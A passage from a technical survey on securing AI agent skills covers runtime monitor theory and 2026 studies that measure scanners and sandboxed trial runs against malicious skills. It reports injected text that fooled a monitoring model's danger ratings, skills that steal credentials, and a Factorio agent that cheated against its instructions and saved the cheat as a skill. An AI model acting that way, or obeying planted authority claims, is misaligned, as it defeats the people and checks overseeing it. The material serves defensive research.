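A check just before the agent sends the email can use the recipient, the body, the user's actual request and a record of what the agent has read, none of which the reviewer had. It can also still stop the call.

### When the reviewer relies on the attacker's text

Suppose a registry reviews the mail skill by reading its specification to learn what data it uses. The specification comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt. If it describes a skill that sends status updates, the reviewer may record the skill that way, and the agent will later take its instructions from the same text. Li, Wang and colleagues call this trust inversion, meaning that an attacker controls what the reviewer treats as the authority for admission. They point to published attacks made through the descriptions that tool servers supply, which a model reads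 to decide how to use each tool.

Ordinary code poses a milder form of this problem. A comment in a script may misdescribe what the script does, but the computer ignores comments, so a careful reviewer can ignore them too and read the instructions that will run. A skill's specification both describes the skill and instructs the model, so the reviewer has no separate set of instructions to read instead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, observes that many skill libraries still rely heavily on natural language because it is easier to write and distribute than code, though much harder to audit rigorously.

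The solution is to take the standard of judgment from a source that the attacker cannot write to. In Necula's scheme, that source is the host's safety policy. PACE derives the agent's authority only from the user's authenticated request, not from anything the model or a skill has written. A reviewer working before installation has no user request to compare with, but could still apply a general policy, such as forbidding mail skills from handling credentials.

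Checking at run time does not by itself remove the circularity. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites an experiment by METR, which evaluates AI models. In it, a language model rated the danger of each tool call out of ten and halted any call rated three or higher until a person decided whether to allow it. When the researchers planted text that falsely claimed the user's authority, the average rating of a harmful action dropped from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of the 30 runs the rating was too low to halt the action. The model had based its ratings on text that contained the false claim.

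### Skills the agent writes for itself

A review at installation also misses any component that does not exist yet, and agents now write some of their own. An agent may finish a task, save the procedure as code or instructions, and load it for the next similar task. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change with use, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

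*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness in which an agent can save instructions, facts, executable skills and roles for subordinate agents. Some entries last for one session, and others remain available in every later session. The harness applies each edit between turns, records what prompted it and keeps earlier versions so they can be restored. The model's weights never change, so a reviewer would find the same model file as before, although the agent's behaviour may have changed considerably. Access to files, the network and credentials depends on the permissions of the environment in which the harness runs, so if the agent has full local access, a skill it has just written does too.

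In one reported incident, an agent playing Factorio, a game about building automated factories, discovered a command interface that let it place resources directly into its machines instead of producing them. It used the shortcut despite recurring prompts not to cheat, then saved it as a reusable skill. Karten and colleagues call this the central safety failure of letting an agent refine its own skills. They conclude that safe deployment requires giving the agent only the access it needs, independently checking the state of the environment, and being able to trace and undo contaminated changes. According to Zabolotnii, the harness applied such changes without review, and later refinement improved the bypass.

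This is a single case from a game, so it does not show how often such things happen. Zabolotnii presents it as a reported incident rather than a controlled evaluation, and does not claim that the safeguards proposed in *Trust Is Not a Score* would have prevented it. Still, the case involved no attacker and no malicious add-on that a scanner could have found beforehand. An interface that rejected those commands would have blocked the shortcut whether or not anyone reviewed the skill.

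One response is to review each new skill when the agent writes it. Many systems already do something like this, but mostly to find out whether the skill works. Of 35 systems that Li tabulates, two have no check on new skills and seven have only an indirect one. Many of the others use unit tests, trial executions or performance on tasks held back for testing. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model proposes limited edits to its harness, the software around it, and the system accepts an edit only if benchmark performance does not fall. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the Factorio shortcut would probably have passed such a check, since it was an effective way to get resources.

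Each change can also be reviewed for safety, but this has the same weaknesses as any scanner. Zabolotnii built a set of checks on the files that a coding agent proposes to write, and had another company's model devise test cases from the written policy alone. The checks let through 35 of 79 changes that broke the policy. After correcting for a flaw in the test set-up and excluding cases outside the checks' stated scope, the figure was 16 of 62. The test cases were constructed, so these figures are not failure rates for real use.

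Repeated review also has to be enforced. An agent with full local access can skip it by writing directly to its skills folder instead of using the harness's procedure for saving a skill, unless some limit on the running agent prevents this.

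## Theory: what a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

A limit on a running agent is only as effective as the mechanism that enforces it. If the agent can edit the list of forbidden folders, or reach those folders by a route the mechanism does not cover, the limit stops only accidental access. Computer scientists worked out the requirements for such a mechanism in the early 1970s, when military organisations wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

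### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a mechanism called a reference monitor. It stands between programs and the things they use, such as files and devices, and allows or refuses each access according to a policy. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls cannot change its code or its rules.
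- It runs on every access, with no route around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Keeping the monitor small makes review useful again. Reviewers can concentrate on one small program that rarely changes, instead of every component anyone installs.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object. Another is least privilege: each program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Under least privilege, the file organiser could read and move files in the downloads folder and do nothing else.

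A system can follow complete mediation and still grant far too much access. The kernel, the core of a desktop computer's operating system, checks each attempt to open a file, but it lets the file organiser's script open the tax returns because the script runs under the user's account.

### Why enforcement and full local access exclude each other

Suppose the monitor is part of the harness, and both the harness and the file organiser's script run under the user's account with no other restrictions.

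1. The user's account can write to the files that hold the monitor's code and rules, and can stop the monitor's process.
2. The script has full local access, so it can rewrite the rules or stop the monitor.
3. The script can also open files and network connections through the operating system, without going through the harness.
4. So the monitor is not tamper-proof, and it does not run on every access.

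A monitor can limit a script to permitted actions only if it runs where the script cannot alter it, such as in the kernel, under another account or on another machine, and every access goes through it. To enforce any limit, the monitor must block something the account could otherwise do, so the script no longer has full local access.

The language model, unlike the script, can act only through the harness, which can refuse any tool call. But a single permitted call may end this protection if it edits the harness's settings or starts a process with full local access. A monitor inside the harness is reliable only if the tools can do neither. Even with broader tools, it can still prevent many accidents, since a model that picks the wrong file to delete will usually try to delete it through an ordinary tool call.

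### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program just before it breaks a policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but not of future steps or of what the program would have done in other runs.

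Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. Let σ be a run (a sequence of steps), and let p(σ) mean that σ is acceptable.

- **Each run counts by itself.** A program satisfies the policy if p(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
- **Nothing later repairs a violation.** If p fails for the steps so far, it fails for every continuation. Otherwise the monitor would have to allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending, and the program might stop before reaching it.
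- **Every violation shows up in finite time.** If p fails for a run, it already fails after some finite number of steps, so there is a definite point at which to halt.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, which means it requires that some specified bad event never happens. For example, "The script never writes to a system folder" is a safety property. "The script eventually releases every file it locks" is not, because the script might still release a file no matter how long it has stayed locked.

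A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that no program waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing.

A runtime monitor can stop a script from writing to a system folder by blocking the write when the script attempts it. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the monitor does not have to predict whether the script will ever attempt the write.

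### One policy and two runs

Schneider represented policies as automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. His simplest example forbids sending any message after reading any file. A version that applies only to secret files needs two states, which can be called Clean and Exposed:

| State | Read a secret file | Send over the network | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
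| Exposed | Allow | Halt | Allow |

Suppose the user has marked the tax returns as secret, and the file organiser fetches its sorting rules from a website. The fetch counts as a send, because the request carries data out of the machine. Here are two runs with the same three intended actions in different orders:

| Step | Run 1 | Decision | Run 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch sorting rules | Allow | Read a tax return | Allow, move to Exposed |
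| 2 | Read a tax return | Allow, move to Exposed | Fetch sorting rules | Halt |
| 3 | Move the tax return | Allow | Move the tax return | Not reached |

In run 1, the request cannot contain anything from the tax return, because the script has not read the return yet. In run 2, the request may be identical, but the automaton does not examine its contents, so it halts a harmless run. The script's author can avoid this false alarm by having the script always fetch the rules first.

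The policy depends on its definitions of "read" and "send". Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the definition has to include them all. If the script copies a tax return into an unmarked file, and the automaton starts the next session in Clean, reading the copy will not change the state. The monitor must either mark copies as secret or keep its state between sessions. An agent's saved notes need the same treatment, since they may repeat what the agent has read.

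The monitor can be built into the program it controls. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes that insert the automaton into the program, much as software fault isolation inserts memory guards. This works only if the rest of the program cannot bypass the inserted code or change the variables that record the automaton's state.

### Monitors that change actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, considered monitors that can also suppress an action without halting the program, or insert an action the program did not request. They set two standards. Soundness means everything that takes effect obeys the policy. Transparency means the monitor does not change the meaning of a run that already obeys the policy.

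They illustrated the extra power of edit automata with a market where a buyer who takes some apples must pay for the same number, either before or after taking them. If the buyer takes three apples before paying, a monitor that can only halt the program has no correct response. If it allows the action, the buyer may never pay, and if it halts the program, it may interrupt a buyer who was about to pay. An edit automaton can hold the action back and release it together with the payment if the payment comes next. Otherwise, the buyer gets no apples.

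The same method could protect files that a script moves between disks. The monitor could hold back each deletion until the script has written the copy. A monitor that can only halt the script could enforce a stricter rule, "copy first, then delete", but it would also stop a script that deleted the file first and then wrote the copy.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs, provided that an algorithm can evaluate the property and that doing nothing satisfies it. It simply withholds all actions until the sequence so far is acceptable. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. An edit automaton can then enforce every computable property that allows doing nothing and meets this condition:

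an endless run is acceptable ⇔ infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable

They called these renewal properties. Every safety property is one, and so is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce that rule.

This extra power depends on the monitor being able to delay the program's actions. Ligatti and colleagues showed that if a monitor must let each step of a valid run through before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then even a monitor that can edit the run can enforce only safety properties. A monitor cannot usefully delay sending an email, for example. As Ligatti and colleagues pointed out, it can't pretend to send the message, wait to see how the program handles the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

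Agents run into this limit constantly, because they usually need the result of one action to choose the next. The monitor can apply file changes to a temporary copy of the folder, so the agent sees the results before they become permanent. The monitor can't do this for a payment or a message to another person.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting compared

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two approaches that work before a program runs: accepting or rejecting the program as it stands, and rewriting it so that it cannot break the policy.

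| Approach | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject before running | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Monitor while running | Also some that no algorithm can decide, if violations appear in finite time and the monitor can prevent them | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Rewrite before running | Also some that no monitor can enforce | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

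A monitor can enforce anything that a check before running can, because it can perform the same check as soon as the program loads. The only exception is the useless policy that rejects every program. This assumes that both have the same information. A reviewer with the source code may enforce a policy that a monitor with only the compiled program cannot. A check before running also finds a problem before the program leaves a job half done.

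Hamlen and colleagues also found that Schneider's conditions were too permissive, because they did not guarantee that a monitor could act in time. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation but cannot prevent it. To act in time, the monitor would have had to predict that further use when the program signaled that it had finished, which is as hard as Turing's halting problem. Similarly, a monitor cannot control what happens to a password after it leaves the computer, so it has to stop the password from leaving.

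The secret-file policy shows what rewriting adds. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence must stay secret from a program. The rewriter changes the program so that every listing of the folder omits that file, without having to determine whether the original program would have revealed it. A sandbox that shows a component only one folder has much the same effect without altering the component. Keeping a password out of a model's context also protects it, whatever instructions the model follows.

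### Secrecy compares runs

A single run cannot show whether a program keeps a secret. Take a program that reads a password, which is either A or B, and then tosses a fair coin to choose whether to send the word "ready" or the word "done". It has four possible runs:

| Password | Sends "ready" | Sends "done" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Possible | Possible |
| B | Possible | Possible |

The word reveals nothing about the password. But if we remove two of the runs, so that the program always sends "ready" for A and "done" for B, the word reveals which password it was.

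Secrecy is not a test that each run passes or fails by itself. If it were, all four original runs would have to pass, including the two that remain in the second program. The second program would then count as safe, but it leaks the password. Schneider made this argument in general form and credited the proof to a 1994 paper by John McLean. A monitor that observes only password A and the word "ready" cannot tell which of the two programs is running. Halting some runs can even create a leak, because an outsider may learn something by noticing which messages fail to arrive.

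Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such policies hyperproperties in a 2010 paper. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so it can require a program's runs to match each other. Noninterference, the idea behind the test in *PACE*, is a hyperproperty. For a program without randomness, two runs whose inputs differ only in the secret are enough to prove a violation if their outputs differ.

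A monitor could run a second copy of the program with a different secret and compare the two. But Hamlen and colleagues noted that two runs can be equivalent overall without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to pause indefinitely, waiting for one copy to catch up. Monitors therefore usually enforce a stricter rule whose violations can be detected in a single run, such as the ban on sending after reading a secret file. The stricter rule causes false alarms like the one in run 2.

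### Leaks through channels that must stay open

In 1973, Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem. A customer gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to its owner. Even if the program's files and messages are blocked, it might encode the data in the customer's bill, which it has to send to the owner. It might also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can measure the load and decode the data. Lampson called this last leak a covert channel, meaning a channel that nobody intended to carry information.

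He proposed isolating the program completely or, where that is impractical, letting the customer control what enters the remaining channels. For example, the customer could fix the format of the bill. Controlling the load on the machine is harder because it means limiting the program's use of the processor and disks.

Covert channels are a minor concern for skills on a personal computer until the user has blocked the easier ways to send data out. They also require someone who can observe the other end. The bill is a closer parallel, because a mail skill has to send mail. A monitor can limit the recipients and require fixed wording, but each restriction makes the skill less useful.

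### Legitimate authority, misused

Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

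The operating system had correctly found that the compiler had permission, but it had not checked on whose behalf the compiler was writing. Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler a capability, which identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output with the user's permission and statistics with its own.

This works for a compiler because its code determines which file serves which purpose. But when an agent's model calls the mail tool, the call does not show whether the user's request or a stranger's text prompted it. A web page can therefore cause the agent to use its permission to send mail against the user, and a monitor that checks only whether the agent may send mail will allow it.

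Permitted actions can also do harm without any attacker, as when the file organiser deletes a contract it mistook for a duplicate. No monitor can enforce "never delete a file the user still wants" from the sequence of actions alone, because deleting a wanted file looks the same as deleting an unwanted one. But a monitor can enforce a limit of 20 deletions per session, which is a safety property. It can also move each file to a holding folder instead of deleting it. Both measures reduce the damage from a mistake.

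### The gap between checking and acting

A correct check can fail to protect anything if something changes before the action takes effect. Suppose a monitor confirms that a file name refers to a document in the downloads folder. If another program then points the name to a different file, the harness will act on a file the monitor never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The remedy is to open the file once, then check and act on that open file without looking up the name again.

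Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Review before installation, used alone, relies on an earlier result for as long as the component stays installed. A runtime check shortens the gap between the check and the action to a moment, but that can still be long enough for another program to interfere.

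According to Schneider, enforcement requires the monitor's input to correspond to what the program actually executes. An approval prompt can easily fail this condition. If a user approves a command that runs a script by name, the script's contents may change before the command starts. The harness could compare a digital fingerprint of the script with the approved version just before running it, but the script could still change in the short gap between the check and the run. It is safer to copy the script to a place where the component cannot write, check the copy, and run that copy.

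A command's effect can also change between the check and the action. A command to delete every file whose name matches a pattern will delete whatever matches when it runs, including files added after the check. The harness can instead turn the pattern into a list of specific files, have the monitor check the list, and delete only those files. Approval for an action that has a new effect each time it runs, such as a payment, should also expire after one use. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the payment without another check.

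## Experiments: scanners and trial runs on agent skills

Rice's theorem rules out a review that is right about every skill, but one that is right about most could still protect many users. A review can be judged by its detection rate, the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless skills it flags. Several research groups measured both in 2026. The best methods caught around nine in ten of the malicious skills in their tests, but the figures depend heavily on which skills the researchers chose.

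### Three ways to examine a skill

Pattern rules are the oldest of the three. A scanner searches the skill's files for text or code that the scanner's developers associate with attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it at once. Some scanners also trace data through a script and can report that a value read from a password file reaches a network call. A scan takes a few seconds and usually gives the same result every time. But it can check only the contents of the files, and many of the rules also match harmless skills. An ordinary installer, for example, downloads a program and runs it.

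A scanner can instead use a language model to judge whether a skill is safe, giving it the skill's files and usually a checklist of threats. The model can compare the skill's stated purpose with its instructions, which a pattern can't do. But the model still relies on text that the skill's author wrote.

In a trial run, an agent uses the skill in an isolated environment while monitoring software records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. The record gives evidence of what the skill does, even if it includes programs whose code nobody can read. But a harmful skill may leave a clean record because the test environment lacked something that triggers the harmful behaviour, such as a particular file or account.

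*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the last two methods gave different results. A skill's documentation said that it deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model as judge, relied on the documentation and passed the skill. In the trial run, dummy files in the cleanup folder disappeared without confirmation, but they remained when the agent did the same task without the skill. The skill's author may only have been careless, but the user would still lose the files.

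### Runtime Skill Audit

The tasks in a trial run need to fit the skill being tested. When Li, Ying and colleagues ran skills on tasks chosen without first reading the source, they caught only 8% of the malicious skills in one test set and 4% in another, because the tasks rarely set off the harmful behaviour.

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, therefore build a separate test, which they call a probe, for each skill:

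1. A language model reads the skill and lists the tools it might use, sorted into groups such as files, shell, web and memory. It also notes the skill's apparent purpose and the sensitive data it could touch.
2. From this profile, the model writes a request that an ordinary user might make and that would exercise the riskiest parts of the skill.
3. The system prepares whatever the request needs, such as folders, dummy credentials or saved memory. If the skill expects an outside application, the system supplies a stand-in that records how the skill tries to use it.
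4. OpenClaw carries out the request in isolation, with no other skill enabled. If the run breaks down before it reaches the part under test, a model diagnoses the fault and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
5. A model reads the record and chooses one of four verdicts: harmless, harmful and executed, harmful but blocked, or uncertain.

Their example is a file organiser that also picks out certain files and sends them elsewhere. To someone reading the skill, this looks like ordinary file management. If the folder in a trial run contained a dummy credentials file, the record would show whether the skill selects and sends that file.

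The test used 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. The malicious ones followed attacks from two earlier research collections. They included 12 that steal credentials or send data out, 8 that attack through an installer, and 6 that misuse payments or accounts. The harmless ones came from OpenClaw's public skills, with labels based on an earlier study and a manual check.

| Method | Type | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
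|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, general rules | Pattern rules | 0% | 2% |
| ClawScan | Pattern rules | 2% | 6% |
| Semgrep, rules adapted to skills | Pattern rules | 34% | 0% |
| Aguara | Pattern rules | 64% | 14% |
| SkillScanner | Default scanner | 70% | 12% |
| SkillScanner, language-model variant | Model as judge | 98% | 90% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | Trial run | 88% | 8% |

The language-model variant of SkillScanner caught all but one malicious skill, but only by flagging nearly every skill. The trial runs caught 44 of the 50 malicious skills, nine more than the default SkillScanner. Lan and Xiao report an overall accuracy of 77% for SkillScanner, 13 percentage points below the trial runs. The two rates in the table imply 79% for SkillScanner, which would make the gap 11 points.

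The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about false alarms. The rates of 12% and 8% represent six skills and four skills, a difference that could easily be chance. For the trial runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 19% for false alarms and about 76% to 94% for detection.

The malicious and harmless skills in the sample also differ in the kind of work they do. Lan and Xiao class 31 of the malicious skills under network use, payments or messaging, and none of the harmless ones. A method that simply flagged skills for using the network would do well on such a set, but it would also flag many harmless mail and payment skills in a real registry.

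"Detection" has a generous meaning here too, because a skill counts as caught if the agent recognised the harmful part and refused to run it. In the paper's worked case, a skill claimed to summarise reports. The agent read the helper script, saw that it would send credentials out and refused to run it, so no data left the sandbox. The verdict was right, but it came from a language model reading code, and a less cautious model might have run the script.

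Lan and Xiao gave the system lessons from an initial set of ten skills and a hand-written summary of common attacks on skills. Without these, detection fell to 82% and false alarms doubled to 16%. That is still useful, but the malicious skills in the test were modelled on known attacks, so a new kind of attack would probably be harder to catch.

### Adding a trial run to a scanner

A registry can combine methods. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, built a hybrid in which a language model decides using the findings from pattern rules and a trial run.

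The researchers collected 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills. Half of the malicious skills came from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a public test collection, and half from the security company Datadog. Of the harmless skills, 100 came from *MalSkillBench* and 200 from a curated public list, whose skills the researchers did not check for security themselves. They used 560 skills to develop their rules and set alert thresholds, and held back 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills for the test.

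The pattern layer has 58,674 rules. In the trial run, Claude Opus 4.8 works with the skill for up to five minutes and is told to carry out only safe steps. It skips any unsafe step and records the skill's instruction. If that instruction can be traced to the skill's own files, it counts as evidence even though nothing harmful happened. A group of models led by Qwen3.5 122B then weighs the findings against the skill's stated purpose.

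| Method | Caught, of 80 malicious | Flagged, of 60 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (pattern rules) | 26 | 17 |
| YARA rule collections | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| Hybrid's models, skill files only | 54 | 21 |
| The same, with pattern findings | 28 | 3 |
| The same, with trial-run findings | 63 | 5 |
| The same, with both | 68 | 5 |

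Alert counts were nearly useless for identifying malicious skills. Harmless skills set off an average of 106 YARA alerts, compared with 60 for malicious ones, perhaps because the harmless skills were larger.

The last four rows are the most informative, because they use the same models and differ only in the evidence. With trial-run findings, the models caught nine more malicious skills than with the files alone, and false alarms fell from 21 to 5. Pattern findings alone made the models flag so few skills that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. When pattern findings were added to the trial run, the models caught five more malicious skills with no increase in false alarms. The comparison with the language-model version of Cisco's scanner is weaker evidence, as Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge, because they gave that scanner a far smaller model.

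One of the five false alarms was a research tool called research-lookup. Its documentation included a download-and-run command for installing a vendor's program, and the tool sent an access key to the service the key was for. It scored below the threshold for malice in the trial run. The final report listed the install command as harmless in one finding but counted it against the skill in another, and the verdict was "malware" with a score of 92 out of 100.

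Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in the sandbox once. A second run might involve different steps, and the models might read the same record differently, so nobody knows how much these counts would change if the experiment were repeated.

### SkillDetonate

In the two methods above, a language model makes the final decision. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, which instead uses fixed rules about where data went to make that decision.

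An agent uses the skill in a sandbox. The skill's own files, including any it creates during the run, open normally. If the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, the sandbox's file system returns a unique marker instead of the contents. Monitoring in the Linux kernel records every read, write and program start, and the system uses this record to trace where marked data could have gone. Once a process has read a marked file, every file it later writes also counts as marked, even if the data is encoded. The marker also allows data to be traced through the model's context, because the model receives the marker instead of the real key. If the marker appears in something the model writes, it must have come from that file.

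The verdict then depends on two policies. The first is that marked data must not reach a network address outside an approved list. The second is that once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to permitted folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

The first policy is a more precise version of Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a secret file. Ji and colleagues measured the benefit of this precision by switching off the tracking and judging only by the suspicious actions. Detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%.

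With the tracking on, SkillDetonate detected 97% of malicious skills in a synthetic benchmark and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. The 97% is an average over 150 malicious skills in three versions, the original and two that the researchers rewrote to avoid detection. In the studies that tested rewritten skills, they passed most scanners but were less successful at evading trial runs.

SkillDetonate's detection rate on real malicious skills was 87%. Ji and colleagues started with the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench* that researchers had recovered from public registries, and kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that the true rate can only be higher, because the other 81 were excluded for engineering reasons. But a registry has to decide about those 81 as well, so it seems more natural for it to assume a lower rate. If SkillDetonate missed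 them all, its detection rate on the original versions would be about 78%.

Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to record. In other cases the skill needed a live server or an account that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few runs hit the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues attribute the first cause to a limitation of natural language, not a flaw in their design. They may be right, but a user's agent may run a different model and follow the instruction that the test agent ignored.

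Cisco's pattern scanner did better on these 622 skills in their original form, catching 98.6%. Trial runs add the most when an attacker has tried to avoid detection or when false alarms cause serious problems. They also take longer, about 153 seconds per skill compared with 21 for the scanner. Trial runs of 10,000 skills would take nearly 18 days of machine time. A registry could split the work among many machines, but it would have to repeat the runs for updated skills.

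### What these rates would mean in a registry

Half the skills in Lan and Xiao's test were malicious. In a registry very few are, and this changes what a flag means.

**Hypothetical.** A registry receives 10,000 submissions, of which 0.3% are malicious. That is about the share with a malicious verdict in Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, where the verdicts are automated. So there are 30 malicious skills and 9,970 harmless ones. With SkillScanner's rates of 70% and 12%:

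- The scanner catches 0.70 × 30 = 21 malicious skills, and 9 pass.
- It flags 0.12 × 9,970 ≈ 1,196 harmless skills.
- If the registry refuses everything flagged, it admits about 8,783 skills, of which 9, or about 0.1%, are malicious.
- A user with 50 independently chosen skills has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00102)⁵⁰, or about 5%, of holding at least one malicious skill.

In general, if *m* is the malicious share of submissions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

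malicious share of admitted skills = m(1 − d) / [ m(1 − d) + (1 − m)(1 − f) ]

The same calculation for the other methods, with counts rounded to whole skills:

| Review (detection, false alarms) | Malicious caught | Malicious admitted | Harmless refused | Malicious share of admitted | User with 50 skills holds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.30% | 14% |
| SkillScanner (70%, 12%) | 21 | 9 | 1,196 | 0.10% | 5% |
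| Its language-model variant (98%, 90%) | 29 | 1 | 8,973 | 0.06% | 3% |
| Runtime Skill Audit (88%, 8%) | 26 | 4 | 798 | 0.04% | 2% |
| SkillDetonate, benchmark rates (97%, 2%) | 29 | 1 | 199 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Any of these reviews would help. Runtime Skill Audit cuts the user's risk from about one in seven with no review to about one in fifty. The language-model variant lets through fewer malicious skills, but it also refuses nine in ten harmless ones, so a skill it admits is more likely to be malicious than one Runtime Skill Audit admits.

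Most of the skills that SkillScanner and Runtime Skill Audit flag would come from honest authors. Fewer than 2% of the skills that SkillScanner flags would be malicious, and about 3% of those that Runtime Skill Audit flags. Checking each flagged skill by hand for 15 minutes would take about 300 hours for SkillScanner's list, which would contain 21 malicious skills, and about 200 hours for Runtime Skill Audit's.

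Security researchers have long called this problem the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that an intrusion detection system needs a very low false alarm rate because intrusions are rare. In the hypothetical registry, a scanner that detects 88% of malicious skills would need a false alarm rate of at most about 0.26% for at least half the skills it flags to be malicious. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) notes that malware is usually much rarer in practice than in experiments. It recommends reporting precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, instead of figures that look good on balanced samples. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide here, because a scanner that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate in this registry, while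 Runtime Skill Audit would be about 92% accurate.

The 5% and 2% figures hold only if users choose skills independently of which ones are malicious. The risk may be lower for someone who installs only well-known skills, and it is higher for someone who picks a skill because it imitates a well-known name. The calculation also covers only one attempt per malicious skill. If an author submits three different skills, each with an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one gets through about two times in three.

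### How much depends on the test skills

The hypothetical assumes that the rates hold for skills the researchers never tested. Results for Cisco Skill Scanner, which most of these studies include, suggest that the rates might not hold. The figures below are for versions without a language model, run on skills that nobody had rewritten to avoid detection.

| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
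|---|---|---|
| Real malicious skills (Ji and colleagues) | 98.6% | Not measured |
| 140 held-back skills (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 91% | 55% |
| SkillTrustBench (Li, Ying and colleagues) | 79% | 30% |
| Synthetic benchmark (Ji and colleagues) | 64% | 2% |
| *MalSkillBench* (Li, Ying and colleagues) | 45% | 13% |
| Skills from three separate sources (Wang and colleagues) | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Part of this spread comes from settings. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a flag. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted only the more severe alerts and gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file, so it could not inspect scripts. The test skills also matter. The real malicious skills in the first row come from the same collection as the fifth row, where most of the malicious skills are generated. The scanner evidently did much worse on the generated ones.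 The real ones came from only 50 accounts, which researchers traced from public reports of attacks, and scanner developers can read the same reports.

Wang and colleagues combined 13 public sources into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, and tested how the source affects detection. They trained simple text classifiers, which learn which words are typical of malicious skills. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, the best classifier flagged 9% of the harmless ones. When they tested it on sources left out of training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar writing as malicious. Most of the harmless skills in that test came from one source, so the 62.4% figure may not carry over to others.

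Existing scanners did no better on the new sources. SkillFortify had raised no false alarms on its author's generated skills, but on the new sources it flagged half of the harmless skills and caught a quarter of the malicious ones.

This matters for the hybrid method of Truong-Le and colleagues, who developed and tested their rules on skills from the same sources. Two thirds of their harmless skills came from a list that supplied no malicious ones, so some of the differences between the harmless and malicious skills may reflect where they came from. The labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that one source labeled malicious and another harmless.

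Constructed test skills can also favour trial runs. *MalSkillBench* kept a generated skill only if an agent's use of it in a sandbox, for up to six minutes, led to the expected harm or to the agent's refusal to do it. Every generated skill in the collection has therefore already been exposed by one trial run, and a skill that waits a week or needs a particular company's account would have been left out. The benchmark's harmless skills are the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub, all of which had passed the registry's own screening. If that screening missed a malicious skill, a scanner's correct detection of it would be counted as a false alarm.

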